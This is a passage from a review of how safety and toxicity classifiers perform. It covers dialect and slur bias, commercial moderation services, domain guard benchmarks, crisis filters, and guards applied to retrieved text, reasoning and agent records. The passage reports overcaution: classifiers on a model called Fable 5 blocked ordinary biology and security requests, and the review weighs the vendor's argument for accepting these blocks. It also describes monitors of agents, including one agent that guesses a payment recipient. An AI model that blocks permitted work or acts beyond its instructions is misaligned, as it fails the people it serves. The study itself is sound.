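Matching tweets by label answers the objection only if the labels are right. Sap and colleagues tested how much labels depend on what annotators know by asking crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets and telling some of them a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. Workers without this information rated tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The figure was 33.1% for workers told the likely dialect and 30.1% for those told to consider race.

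This doesn't establish which ratings were correct. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if the original annotators misread harmless tweets as offensive, the table above understates the gap. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also cites a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

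Another way to answer the objection is to compare two versions of the same message. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. Different rates of abuse can't explain that gap. But a few hand-picked pairs don't show how common such gaps are.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used paired texts on a larger scale to test reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. The models' scores matched human preferences 4% less often, on average, for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English. The texts in African American Language also often received lower scores. Reward models aren't safety classifiers, but the result suggests that the problem persists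 in newer language models.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use slurs for their own group as a joke, a greeting or a sign of pride. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on research into "mock impoliteness", playful rudeness that helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility. A toxicity scorer that doesn't account for this function can penalise the people it is supposed to protect. In one comparison, Perspective rated tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

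That comparison is hard to interpret because white nationalists can express hateful ideas politely, and a tool that measures rudeness may correctly give such tweets low scores. The result is stronger evidence against using toxicity scores to find hate than against Perspective's ability to detect rude words.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, designed a test that avoids the question of true rates. They took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and replaced the slur in each with eight others in turn. Transgender and non-binary annotators then judged each post twice, first supposing that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and then supposing that the author didn't. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful when the author was supposed to be a member of the group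 and 82.4% when not. A classifier that is given only the text has to score both cases the same, so it can't do well on both.

Telling a language model who wrote a post can make it less likely to flag harmless posts by group members. Without that information, GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 80% of these posts, a rate calculated from its published precision and recall. With the author's identity and four worked examples in the prompt, it flagged about 37%. Llama 2's rate fell from about 70% to 21%, and it still caught 78% of the harmful posts. A site could give similar instructions to a policy-prompted guard, but the site would need to know who wrote each post, and anyone can claim to belong to a group.

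Dorn and colleagues also report that the models did worst on posts whose wording clearly showed the author was a group member, with F1 scores of at most 0.24. Most of that drop seems to come from how few of these posts were harmful. Every published recall figure for the 464 posts is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that only about 15 were harmful. GPT-3.5 flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this subset, which is very poor but better than the 80% it flagged overall.

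The tweets were also hard cases, because the team chose ones that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, had rated highly toxic. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested Detoxify on harmless sentences containing queer slang and concluded that it did better on them than on reclaimed slurs. The comparison is rough, because a test on only harmless sentences measures the false positive rate, whereas Dorn and colleagues reported F1. Still, slurs plausibly cause more errors than slang in general.

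### In-group annotators disagree too

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) show in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that hiring annotators from a group whose language outsiders may misread doesn't produce a single correct label. They recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers. Each person annotated 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed. For each post, they said whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech if the author was a member of the group, and whether it should if the author was not.

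Chance and colleagues' annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected at random, no question scored above 0.33 for any of the three slurs. Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed far more often, on 83% of posts when they assumed the author was a group member. They had a written definition of harm, whereas Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked for personal preferences, which may explain part of the difference.

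The team also compared Perspective's "identity attack" score with the share of annotators who wanted a post reported. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective gave none of these posts a score below 0.40. For the b-word, which is now common in advertising and everyday speech, the scores matched the annotators' judgements slightly better if the author was a woman. The method treats Perspective's scores as probabilities, which they aren't. A scorer that rates everything high will also fit stricter judgements better. But some individual errors are unmistakable, such as the score for a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the British slang word for them. It was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported the post.

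### Five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, checked whether companies had fixed these well-known faults in the services they offer to other websites. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. The texts came from four English datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse, while SBIC and ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate, such as stereotypes and insinuations without slurs. Each cell below gives the share of harmless texts flagged, then the share of hateful texts missed:

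| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

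The 33% figure for OpenAI is probably a mistake, because the 70.3% accuracy reported for the same test would mean the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

Perspective did well on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw also published. Its AUC was 0.97, close to the 0.97 to 0.99 in Jigsaw's own documentation. On the other three datasets, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.83. Perspective's failure on ToxiGen is partly due to the threshold. Its AUC there was 0.83, so a lower threshold could have caught many more hateful texts, with more false alarms.

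Error rates also differed depending on which group the texts were about. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Most services missed a lot of hate against disabled people. These comparisons depend on the labels, and texts about some groups might be harder to classify than texts about others.

To get around this, the team replaced words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority group and left the rest of each sentence alone. This produced more than 25,000 pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. Most minority terms raised the score. LGBTQIA+ terms raised it most, and words for gay people raised it by an average of 0.24. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score slightly, which could make hate against them easier to miss. The team could not reliably measure the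 effect of disability terms, because the templates contained no usable ones and HateXplain had very few.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of about 2,000 errors. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms but only 6% of Perspective's. Replies that argued against hate made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms, and reclaimed language up to 10%. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses. The two researchers disagreed with the datasets' labels on up to 13% of a service's false alarms, which they judged to be hateful.

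Changing the threshold can't fix both kinds of error, because raising it lets through more implicit hate and lowering it removes more of the replies to that hate. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity model on different dialects and likewise concluded that one group loses more posts than the other at any sensitivity setting.

Outsiders can measure these disparities but often can't trace their cause. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective might over-flag a dialect because of who annotated the training data, what instructions they had or which texts they saw, and that Jigsaw never published enough to tell which. The 2024 error rates may also be out of date, since the models may have changed. OpenAI, for example, offers its moderation service under a name that always refers to the latest model, so the model can change without the customer doing anything.

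## Use in specialist fields

A classifier trained on everyday language may flag a programmer's "kill the process" or a virologist's mention of a dangerous pathogen, because the words resemble those of a threat or a plan for a weapon. Classifiers can also miss harms specific to a field. For example, a bank's chatbot that politely recommends a particular share may break rules on financial advice, and a general guard model usually has no category for that.

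### Nineteen guard models in eight fields

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guard models in social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. Their benchmark is distinct from PolyGuard, the multilingual guard model. They used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policies, including company codes of conduct and guidance from regulators and bar associations. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that break a rule, along with harmless texts on the same topics. About half of the 100,000 or so texts are harmful, so a model that flagged every text would again get an F1 of about 67 out of 100.

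| Guard model | Social media (messaging) | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 76.8 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
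| OpenAI omni-moderation | 22.0 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 59.1 |

The best classifier depends on the field. LLM Guard beats Granite Guardian on social media messages but trails it by 17 points in education. A classifier's scores can differ widely even between fields that sound alike. Llama Guard 3 scores 81.6 on cybersecurity, which covers malware and phishing, but 13.8 on code generation, which covers insecure or biased programs.

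A newer version of a classifier isn't always better. In tests based on rules for Instagram, Llama Guard's average F1 across 23 kinds of harm rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth. Most of the gain came from less common categories such as misinformation, while F1 for hate speech fell slightly, from 0.78 in version 3 to 0.73 in version 4. Some drops elsewhere were larger. Llama Guard 2 caught 36% of the harmful texts about code, compared with 7.5% for the 8B model of version 3 and 29% for version 4. Kang and colleagues warn that training a guard on new risks may weaken it on old ones, so an upgrade is a reason to repeat local validation.

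Some of the apparent reversals are probably artefacts of F1. Llama Guard 2 outscores Llama Guard 4 in finance, but its recall of 83% and F1 of 65 imply a precision of only about 53%, so it apparently flagged most of the harmless finance texts too. Kang and colleagues also conclude that smaller guards can beat larger ones, based partly on Llama Guard 3, whose 1B model had a higher average F1 than its 8B model. But the 1B model's F1 and recall are both close to 50% in every field, which is roughly what random guessing would produce on this benchmark.

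Many of the rules cover conduct that these guards' developers never intended them to detect, and language models wrote the texts. A low score is therefore good evidence that a guard can't replace a field's own rules, but weaker evidence that it does its original job badly.

### Software engineering

Software developers noticed the vocabulary problem early. In *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) tested five detectors on 6,533 comments from code reviews, where programmers check each other's changes, and 4,140 messages from a developers' chat room. Perspective's F1 was 0.86 on a sample of Jigsaw's own test data, 0.75 on the chat messages and 0.52 on the code reviews. Six in ten of the code-review comments it flagged were harmless.

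The toxicity detectors misclassified technical terms such as "dead code", "dump", "daemon" and "naked pointers", and self-deprecating remarks such as "Maybe a stupid question". Perspective's recall on code reviews was 76%, but this is probably an overestimate. The sample included every comment that Perspective had scored above 0.5 but only 3,320 of the more than 1.3 million others, so it left out most of the comments in which Perspective could have missed toxicity.

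Retraining detectors on code reviews has worked better than replacing technical words with neutral ones. One general detector's F1 on code reviews rose from 0.41 to 0.88 after training on labelled examples. STRUDEL, an earlier detector for software discussions, used word replacement in part of its analysis, and its F1 on code reviews was 0.50, slightly below Perspective's. Replacing words such as "kill" can also hide real abuse, since developers do sometimes write "go kill yourself".

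The same team later helped build ToxiCR, a detector trained on 19,651 code-review texts, and checked it again before applying it to 101.5 million comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) report in *The Landscape of Toxicity* that two people read 600 of the comments ToxiCR had flagged and judged 532 of them toxic, a precision of about 89%, close to the 91% in its original test. To measure recall, they relabelled uncivil comments from locked GitHub discussions, and ToxiCR caught 87% of the toxic ones. The precision check is convincing because the 600 comments were a random sample of those ToxiCR flagged. The recall figure is less certain because moderators usually lock a discussion after it has become heated, and toxicity may be subtler in ordinary discussions.

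General models now seem to fail mainly on subtle toxicity. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, tested Nemotron-3-Super, a general language model with 120 billion parameters, on 898 labelled GitHub conversations. It raised no false alarms on the 696 harmless conversations but missed 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Toxicity on GitHub often takes the form of condescension or curt dismissal, without swearing. A modern model may correctly classify "kill the process" as harmless and still miss comments that drive newcomers away from a project.

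A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably reveal these errors. When Rahman and colleagues used a smaller model and sent its least confident answers to human reviewers, they caught only 14% of its mistakes. They then had the model rate each conversation for features such as escalation and subtle criticism, and trained a second, simple model to predict the first model's mistakes from those ratings. This caught 69% of the mistakes, with people reviewing about 9% of the conversations.

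Purpose-built detectors still have trouble with technical terms. In *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one on 38,761 code-review texts and reached an F1 of 0.97. Its remaining errors included mistaking technical terms for profanity and missing mockery and passive aggression. A detector can also be used in a new setting within the same field. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025) used ToxiCR and a Llama model to help select 203 bug-report discussions, 81 of which human reviewers judged toxic.

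### Finance

In finance, the larger problem is missing risk categories. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists risks for investment firms and their technology suppliers, including giving investment advice, disclosing confidential information and helping with market manipulation. The team, from the financial data company Bloomberg, tested four guard models on 10,400 requests from exercises in which staff tried to make financial AI systems misbehave. Most requests had labels from at least three annotators, and 5,898 counted as unsafe. The team measured false alarms on a separate set of 649 ordinary business questions.

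Each guard ran first with its standard instructions and then with instructions expanded to describe the financial risks:

| Guard model | Unsafe requests caught, standard | Unsafe requests caught, expanded | Ordinary questions flagged, standard | Ordinary questions flagged, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS (Nvidia) | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
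| ShieldGemma (Google) | 10% | 35% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

ShieldGemma caught far more with the expanded instructions, but it also flagged a third of the ordinary questions. Gehrmann and colleagues think fine-tuning had fixed the guards' original categories too firmly for new instructions to change them. Newer policy-prompted guards might do better, but the study didn't include any.

The low recall is partly due to the list of risks, which also covers irrelevant requests, such as asking a financial chatbot for help with one's love life, that a general guard isn't designed to flag. A fairer test is the category for violence, weapons, drugs and self-harm, which the guards were already supposed to cover. Llama Guard 3's F1 was 0.94 on its developer's test set and 0.34 on this category. ShieldGemma's fell from 0.83 to 0.55 and AEGIS's from 0.76 to 0.58. A lower base rate probably explains part of each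 drop. Definitions also differ somewhat, but Gehrmann and colleagues read examples and concluded that this didn't explain most of the drop. A firm that adds its own detector for investment advice would still need to retest the general guard on the harms the guard is meant to cover.

### Suicidal crisis

Safety classifiers used in health have both missed harmful content and flagged content counted as safe. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, many of which were worded to hide their purpose, while raising almost no false alarms. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a screening system on 250 posts from mental-health forums. The system flagged about 23% of the posts counted as safe, a much higher rate than on a general safety dataset. But those posts were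 counted as safe because of the forum they came from, such as one about depression or anxiety, so some of the flags may have been correct.

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, compared a filter made by the health company Verily with two general tools. They used 1,800 simulated messages of Verily's own and 794 messages from an Nvidia dataset, with clinicians' labels as the reference:

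| Filter | Verily messages: crises caught | Verily messages: false positive rate | Nvidia messages: crises caught | Nvidia messages: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NeMoGuard | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

OpenAI's service looks dangerously poor on the first set and respectable on the second. Much of the difference probably comes from how each set defines a crisis. Verily's messages include psychosis, neglect, eating disorders and substance misuse, which the general tools cover only in part, whereas the Nvidia messages concern suicide and self-harm. The 42% is therefore a good reason not to use the service as a general crisis detector, but it is weak evidence of how well the service detects suicidal messages.

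Verily's filter also looks better on Verily's data, in which 91% of the crisis messages state the danger explicitly and the harmless ones concern matters like appointments and insurance. Most of the study's authors work for the company. On the Nvidia messages, the filter's false positive rate was about 18 times as high. At that rate, if 2% of messages were crises, roughly seven out of eight alerts would be false. Nelson and colleagues therefore recommend the filter for screening, with people checking its alerts.

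Detecting a crisis is a different task from judging how severe it is. A person who wishes they didn't exist needs a different response from one who has chosen a method and time for suicide. Since January 2026, California law has required operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation.

In the most recent comparison, *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested how well AI tools judge the severity of suicide risk. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from Reddit's SuicideWatch forum into four levels, from indirect mentions of suicide to attempts and imminent danger. The team converted OpenAI's moderation scores into the same levels and compared the results with those of language models given clinical instructions. The moderation service's F1, averaged over the four levels, was 0.40 at best. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the prompted models,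 reached 0.56 but still put about four in ten posts at the wrong level.

The moderation service tended to overestimate the danger, rating 69 of the 123 posts at the second most severe level as most severe. It did better at separating the upper two levels from the lower two, with an F1 of 0.86. But 65% of the posts belonged to the upper two levels, so putting every post there would give an F1 of 0.79. On a second dataset, of short statements written by clinicians, its F1 on this split was only 0.40 to 0.43.

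Krishnan and colleagues point out that OpenAI built the service to flag content, not to grade clinical risk, so this use is off-label. Their result may exaggerate the advantage of clinical prompting, because the same psychiatrist wrote the levels, the labels and the instructions for the language models, and the team set the moderation service's cut-offs by hand. Nobody knows what later happened to the people who wrote the posts, so the study measures agreement with a psychiatrist, not how well the tools predict suicide.

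Evidence from real chatbot conversations is scarcer. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read a random sample of 600 from 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot that has its own safety classifier. They found suicidal or self-harm content in six, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources each time. This is encouraging, but a system that misses a third of such cases would still catch all six about one time in eleven.

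### Biology and security research on Claude Fable

Specialists ran into the vocabulary problem on a large scale in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes a security researcher at IBM who complained that the model rejected anything remotely related to her field, even a request to read a blog post. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes an immunologist's complaint that the word "cancer" triggered the biology classifier, and a bug report about a request for help with a security architect's résumé.

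Interference with AI research is harder to assess. According to the same article, Anthropic chose to conceal the interventions it aimed at rival developers of frontier models. A researcher whose legitimate work triggered one might never know, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how often this happened.

Anthropic had expected many of the biology complaints. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When the classifier fires, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. The classifier also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design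 still trigger it.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, which they should also block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, many of which fall in the safety margin.
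- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches, which they should allow. Anthropic regards any blocks here as probable false positives.

The classifier follows its policy as written when it blocks a penetration tester's request, but makes an error when it blocks someone editing a résumé.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its programming tool can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5. Some of that reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy alone. None of these announcements gives the share of harmless requests the classifiers flag or the share of harmful ones they miss. Vetted professionals can apply for models with looser restrictions.

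Anthropic argues for accepting so many false positives on the grounds that missing a harmful request is much worse than blocking a harmless one. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, M the harm from letting a harmful one through and F the harm from blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected harm when p × M > (1 − p) × F. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all requests close to that threshold are harmless. Anthropic believes that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, which would make M very large. Sending blocked requests to Opus 5 instead of refusing them keeps F low for most people. Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone.

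The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on estimates that outsiders can't check, because a large enough M can justify almost any number of false alarms. F also varies greatly between users. A student with a question about cells loses little if Opus 5 answers instead of Fable, while a drug researcher may lose the main reason for using Fable. Anthropic says the retrained classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, most of the original biology blocks resulted from releasing the model early rather than from the protection itself.

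On the whole, this was not off-label use. Anthropic built the classifiers for this product and these subjects, and it knew that they would block harmless requests. The false positives are closer to a side effect listed on a drug's label, though without a figure for how common it is. Treating a flag as evidence that a particular user is dangerous would be off-label, because Anthropic drew the boundary to include people who are almost certainly not dangerous.

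## Use on documents, reasoning and agent actions instead of chat

A classifier can also fail on a subject covered in its training if the text is in a different format. Developers train most guard models on short exchanges between a person and a chatbot. Companies may run the same guards on questions with retrieved documents attached, on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or on logs of an AI agent searching files, sending messages and spending money. These texts are often much longer than a chat. The harmful part may be in the middle, or the passages may be harmful only in combination.

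### Retrieved documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. If the passages are harmless, a guard should classify the longer prompt the same way as the question alone.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether adding retrieved documents changes a safety classifier's verdict. They attached five relevant Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and tested three versions of Llama Guard, plus two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which they gave Llama Guard's instructions. On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4, the least stable, changed its verdict on 24% of requests. About 90% of its changes were from right to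 wrong, so it missed roughly 19 more harmful requests in every hundred with the passages attached.

Length doesn't seem to be the main cause, because one passage changed almost as many verdicts as ten. The subject of the passages had no consistent effect. Random Wikipedia passages changed fewer verdicts than relevant ones for three of the guards and more for the other two.

The team also tested the guards on chatbot answers. Adding the passages to the question while keeping the answer the same changed 8.4% of verdicts. These answers had no labels, so the researchers read 150 of the changed verdicts and judged that 64% had gone from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was now the most stable of the three Llama Guards, so stability on requests is a poor guide to stability on answers. Asking for more reasoning, or adjusting the instructions to account for the documents, helped only slightly.

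A system that still has the question separate from the documents could avoid part of the problem by screening the question first. The documents would need their own check because they might contain prompt injections.

### Written reasoning

A model's reasoning can contain harmful content even when its final answer is harmless. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model's reasoning describes ways to hide it, but its final answer is a refusal, so a guard that screens only the answer would miss the harmful content.

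To test how well guard models classify reasoning, the team collected 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer from four models, two of which had been modified to stop refusing. Three larger language models labelled each part as safe or unsafe, and each part received the majority label. The table shows some of the F1 scores, out of 100. Its last row is calculated from the published shares of unsafe texts, which were 57% for prompts, 46% for reasoning and 45% for answers.

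| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| Average of 18 guards | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| Flagging everything | about 73 | about 63 | about 62 |

The guards' average score falls by more than 9 points from prompts to reasoning, but the score a guard would get by flagging every text also falls, because fewer of the reasoning texts are unsafe. Comparing reasoning with final answers is fairer because the two have nearly the same share of unsafe texts, and the average gap between them is about 4 points. The drop from prompts to reasoning also varies widely between guards. WildGuard loses 27 points, which is too many for the base rate to explain, whereas YuFeng-XGuard loses only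 4.

What should count as harmful is also less clear in reasoning. A model may describe a dangerous method only to work out why it should refuse, and whether that does any harm depends partly on who can read the reasoning. People relabelled a text only when none of the quotations supporting the language models' majority label matched it, so some of the guards' apparent errors may be disagreements with those models about what counts as harmful.

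### Fitting an agent's record into a guard

An agent's record contains the user's request, the agent's actions and its tools' outputs. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested guards on ATBench, which has 500 synthetic records averaging nine turns. A record counts as unsafe if the agent does anything unsafe, even if its last message is harmless. If the agent encounters an attack and refuses to comply, the record counts as safe.

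Most of the guards received the whole record in their usual templates. Google's ShieldGemma can process only 8,192 tokens at a time, so the team converted the records for it:

1. Split the record into turns.
2. Pair each message from the user or a tool with the agent's response to it.
3. Ask the guard about each pair separately.
4. Call the record unsafe if the guard flags any pair that starts with a user message. Ignore the verdicts on the other pairs.

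The fourth step discards much of what an agent does. In one of the study's cases, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three people with that name in the user's contacts, guesses that the user means a coworker and sends the money. The first pair contains the request and the search, which are harmless. The second contains the three contacts and the payment, but its verdict doesn't count because it starts with a tool's output. An agent often makes many tool calls after a single request, and this conversion would ignore nearly all of them. The largest ShieldGemma caught only 2.8% of the unsafe records, but that result is weak evidence of how it would do with a better conversion.

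Counting every pair would raise the false positive rate for whole records. If a guard flagged 5% of harmless pairs and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, of harmless records with nine pairs. A team that combines verdicts this way needs a much lower false positive rate on each piece than it would accept for the whole record.

Seeing the whole record didn't help the other content guards much. Llama Guard 3 caught 6.8% of the unsafe records and Qwen3Guard caught 10.8%, both without any false alarms. Their templates probably explain part of this, because both limit the assessment to the last message. If that message is a payment confirmation, "safe" may be the right label for it. GPT-5.2, a general model, caught 97.6%, but its instructions covered unsafe actions anywhere in the record. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much better general models are at the task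 itself.

The study's own guard, also called AgentDoG, was trained on synthetic records of the same kind. Its 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 93.0 on ATBench. The test records involved different tools from the training records, but the same procedure generated both.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

Even a conversion that counts every piece will miss harm that arises only when the pieces are combined. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, describe a shopping agent with a limit of one cake and a budget of $200. Each purchase may be fine alone even though the whole basket breaks both rules. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists TraceSafe and ATBench among the benchmarks that score complete records to cover such risks.

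A guard that reads the record only after the agent has finished can detect overspending but can't prevent it. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested in *PASTABench* whether a monitor can step in at the right moment. They simulated 1,139 tasks that go wrong gradually, then marked the first turn with a warning sign and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor reads the record one turn at a time and succeeds if it stops the agent between those points and identifies the specific type of danger.

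The monitors were 16 general-purpose language models, most of them now old, and none was a dedicated guard model. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 40.7% of tasks. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 47% of tasks and too late in fewer than 1%. Every task contained a real danger, so the test doesn't measure how often a monitor would interrupt work that was harmless throughout.

Many models seemed to react to alarming words. When Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from stopping too early to stopping in time in 115 tasks, compared with 27 for the open model QwQ-32B. They conclude that closed models follow the situation better and open models depend more on vocabulary. But a model that waits longer once a word is removed was presumably reacting to that word, so the larger number could also mean that Gemini was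 more sensitive to vocabulary than QwQ-32B.

### Whole records and single actions

To prevent harm, a guard has to judge an action before the agent carries it out. Training on complete records doesn't necessarily prepare it for this. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares AgentDoG with Qwen3-4B, the general model it was fine-tuned from. The comparison uses three collections of complete records and two of single actions, in which the guard sees the history and the proposed next step. The table also includes TS-Guard, which was trained on single actions, and the paper's own guard, StepGuard.

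| Model | Whole records: F1 | Single actions: F1 | Single actions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.3 | 69.2 | 79.3% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 77.8 | 61.1 | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard 7B | 58.4 | 79.9 | 84.0% |
| StepGuard 4B | 83.3 | 84.1 | 84.8% |

The fine-tuning that improved AgentDoG on whole records apparently made it worse at judging single actions. The main problem seems to be false alarms. In a further analysis by class, AgentDoG recognised 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones. Perhaps a guard trained to detect unsafe behaviour anywhere in a record also flags a harmless next step because something earlier looks suspicious.

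Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on groups of agent records that are identical up to a risky moment. The agent then takes the unsafe action in one version, refuses in another, and finds a safe way to continue in a third. Because the history is the same, the guard has to base its verdict on the action.

With StepGuard protecting a working agent, attacks succeeded 77% less often across two benchmarks, and the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 points. On a third benchmark, AgentHarm, the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. A guard that scores well on recorded actions can still stop an agent from completing many legitimate tasks.

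### Does form matter more than subject?

Some guards trained on agent records lose little accuracy when the subject changes. Wen and colleagues trained PolicyGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, to decide whether a web agent's recorded actions break a written rule. The records came from five kinds of site: a code-hosting service, a map, Reddit, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. The team left each kind out of training in turn. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the sites used in training and 90.8% on the ones left out, with losses ranging from 1.9 to 3.4 points. The Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models scored between 42% and 58% on the full benchmark, where always answering "no violation" would score about 58%.

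StepGuard's developers found something similar for sources of risk. The model they started from had an F1 of 35.6 on six sources. An early version of StepGuard, trained only on two other sources (harmful user requests and injected instructions), scored 78.1 on those six. Training on all eight raised this to 80.7.

These results suggest that a guard can learn to classify agent records on subjects missing from its training data. But the sites left out of PolicyGuard's training resembled the others in almost every respect except subject. The same agent produced all the records in the same simulated web environment, and the team rewrote them with one fixed list of verbs, such as "click" and "scroll". GPT-4o drafted the rules, and another language model labelled most of the examples. PolicyGuard also receives the relevant rule with each record, so it only has to compare the two and doesn't need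 to have learned what is forbidden on a map site, for example.

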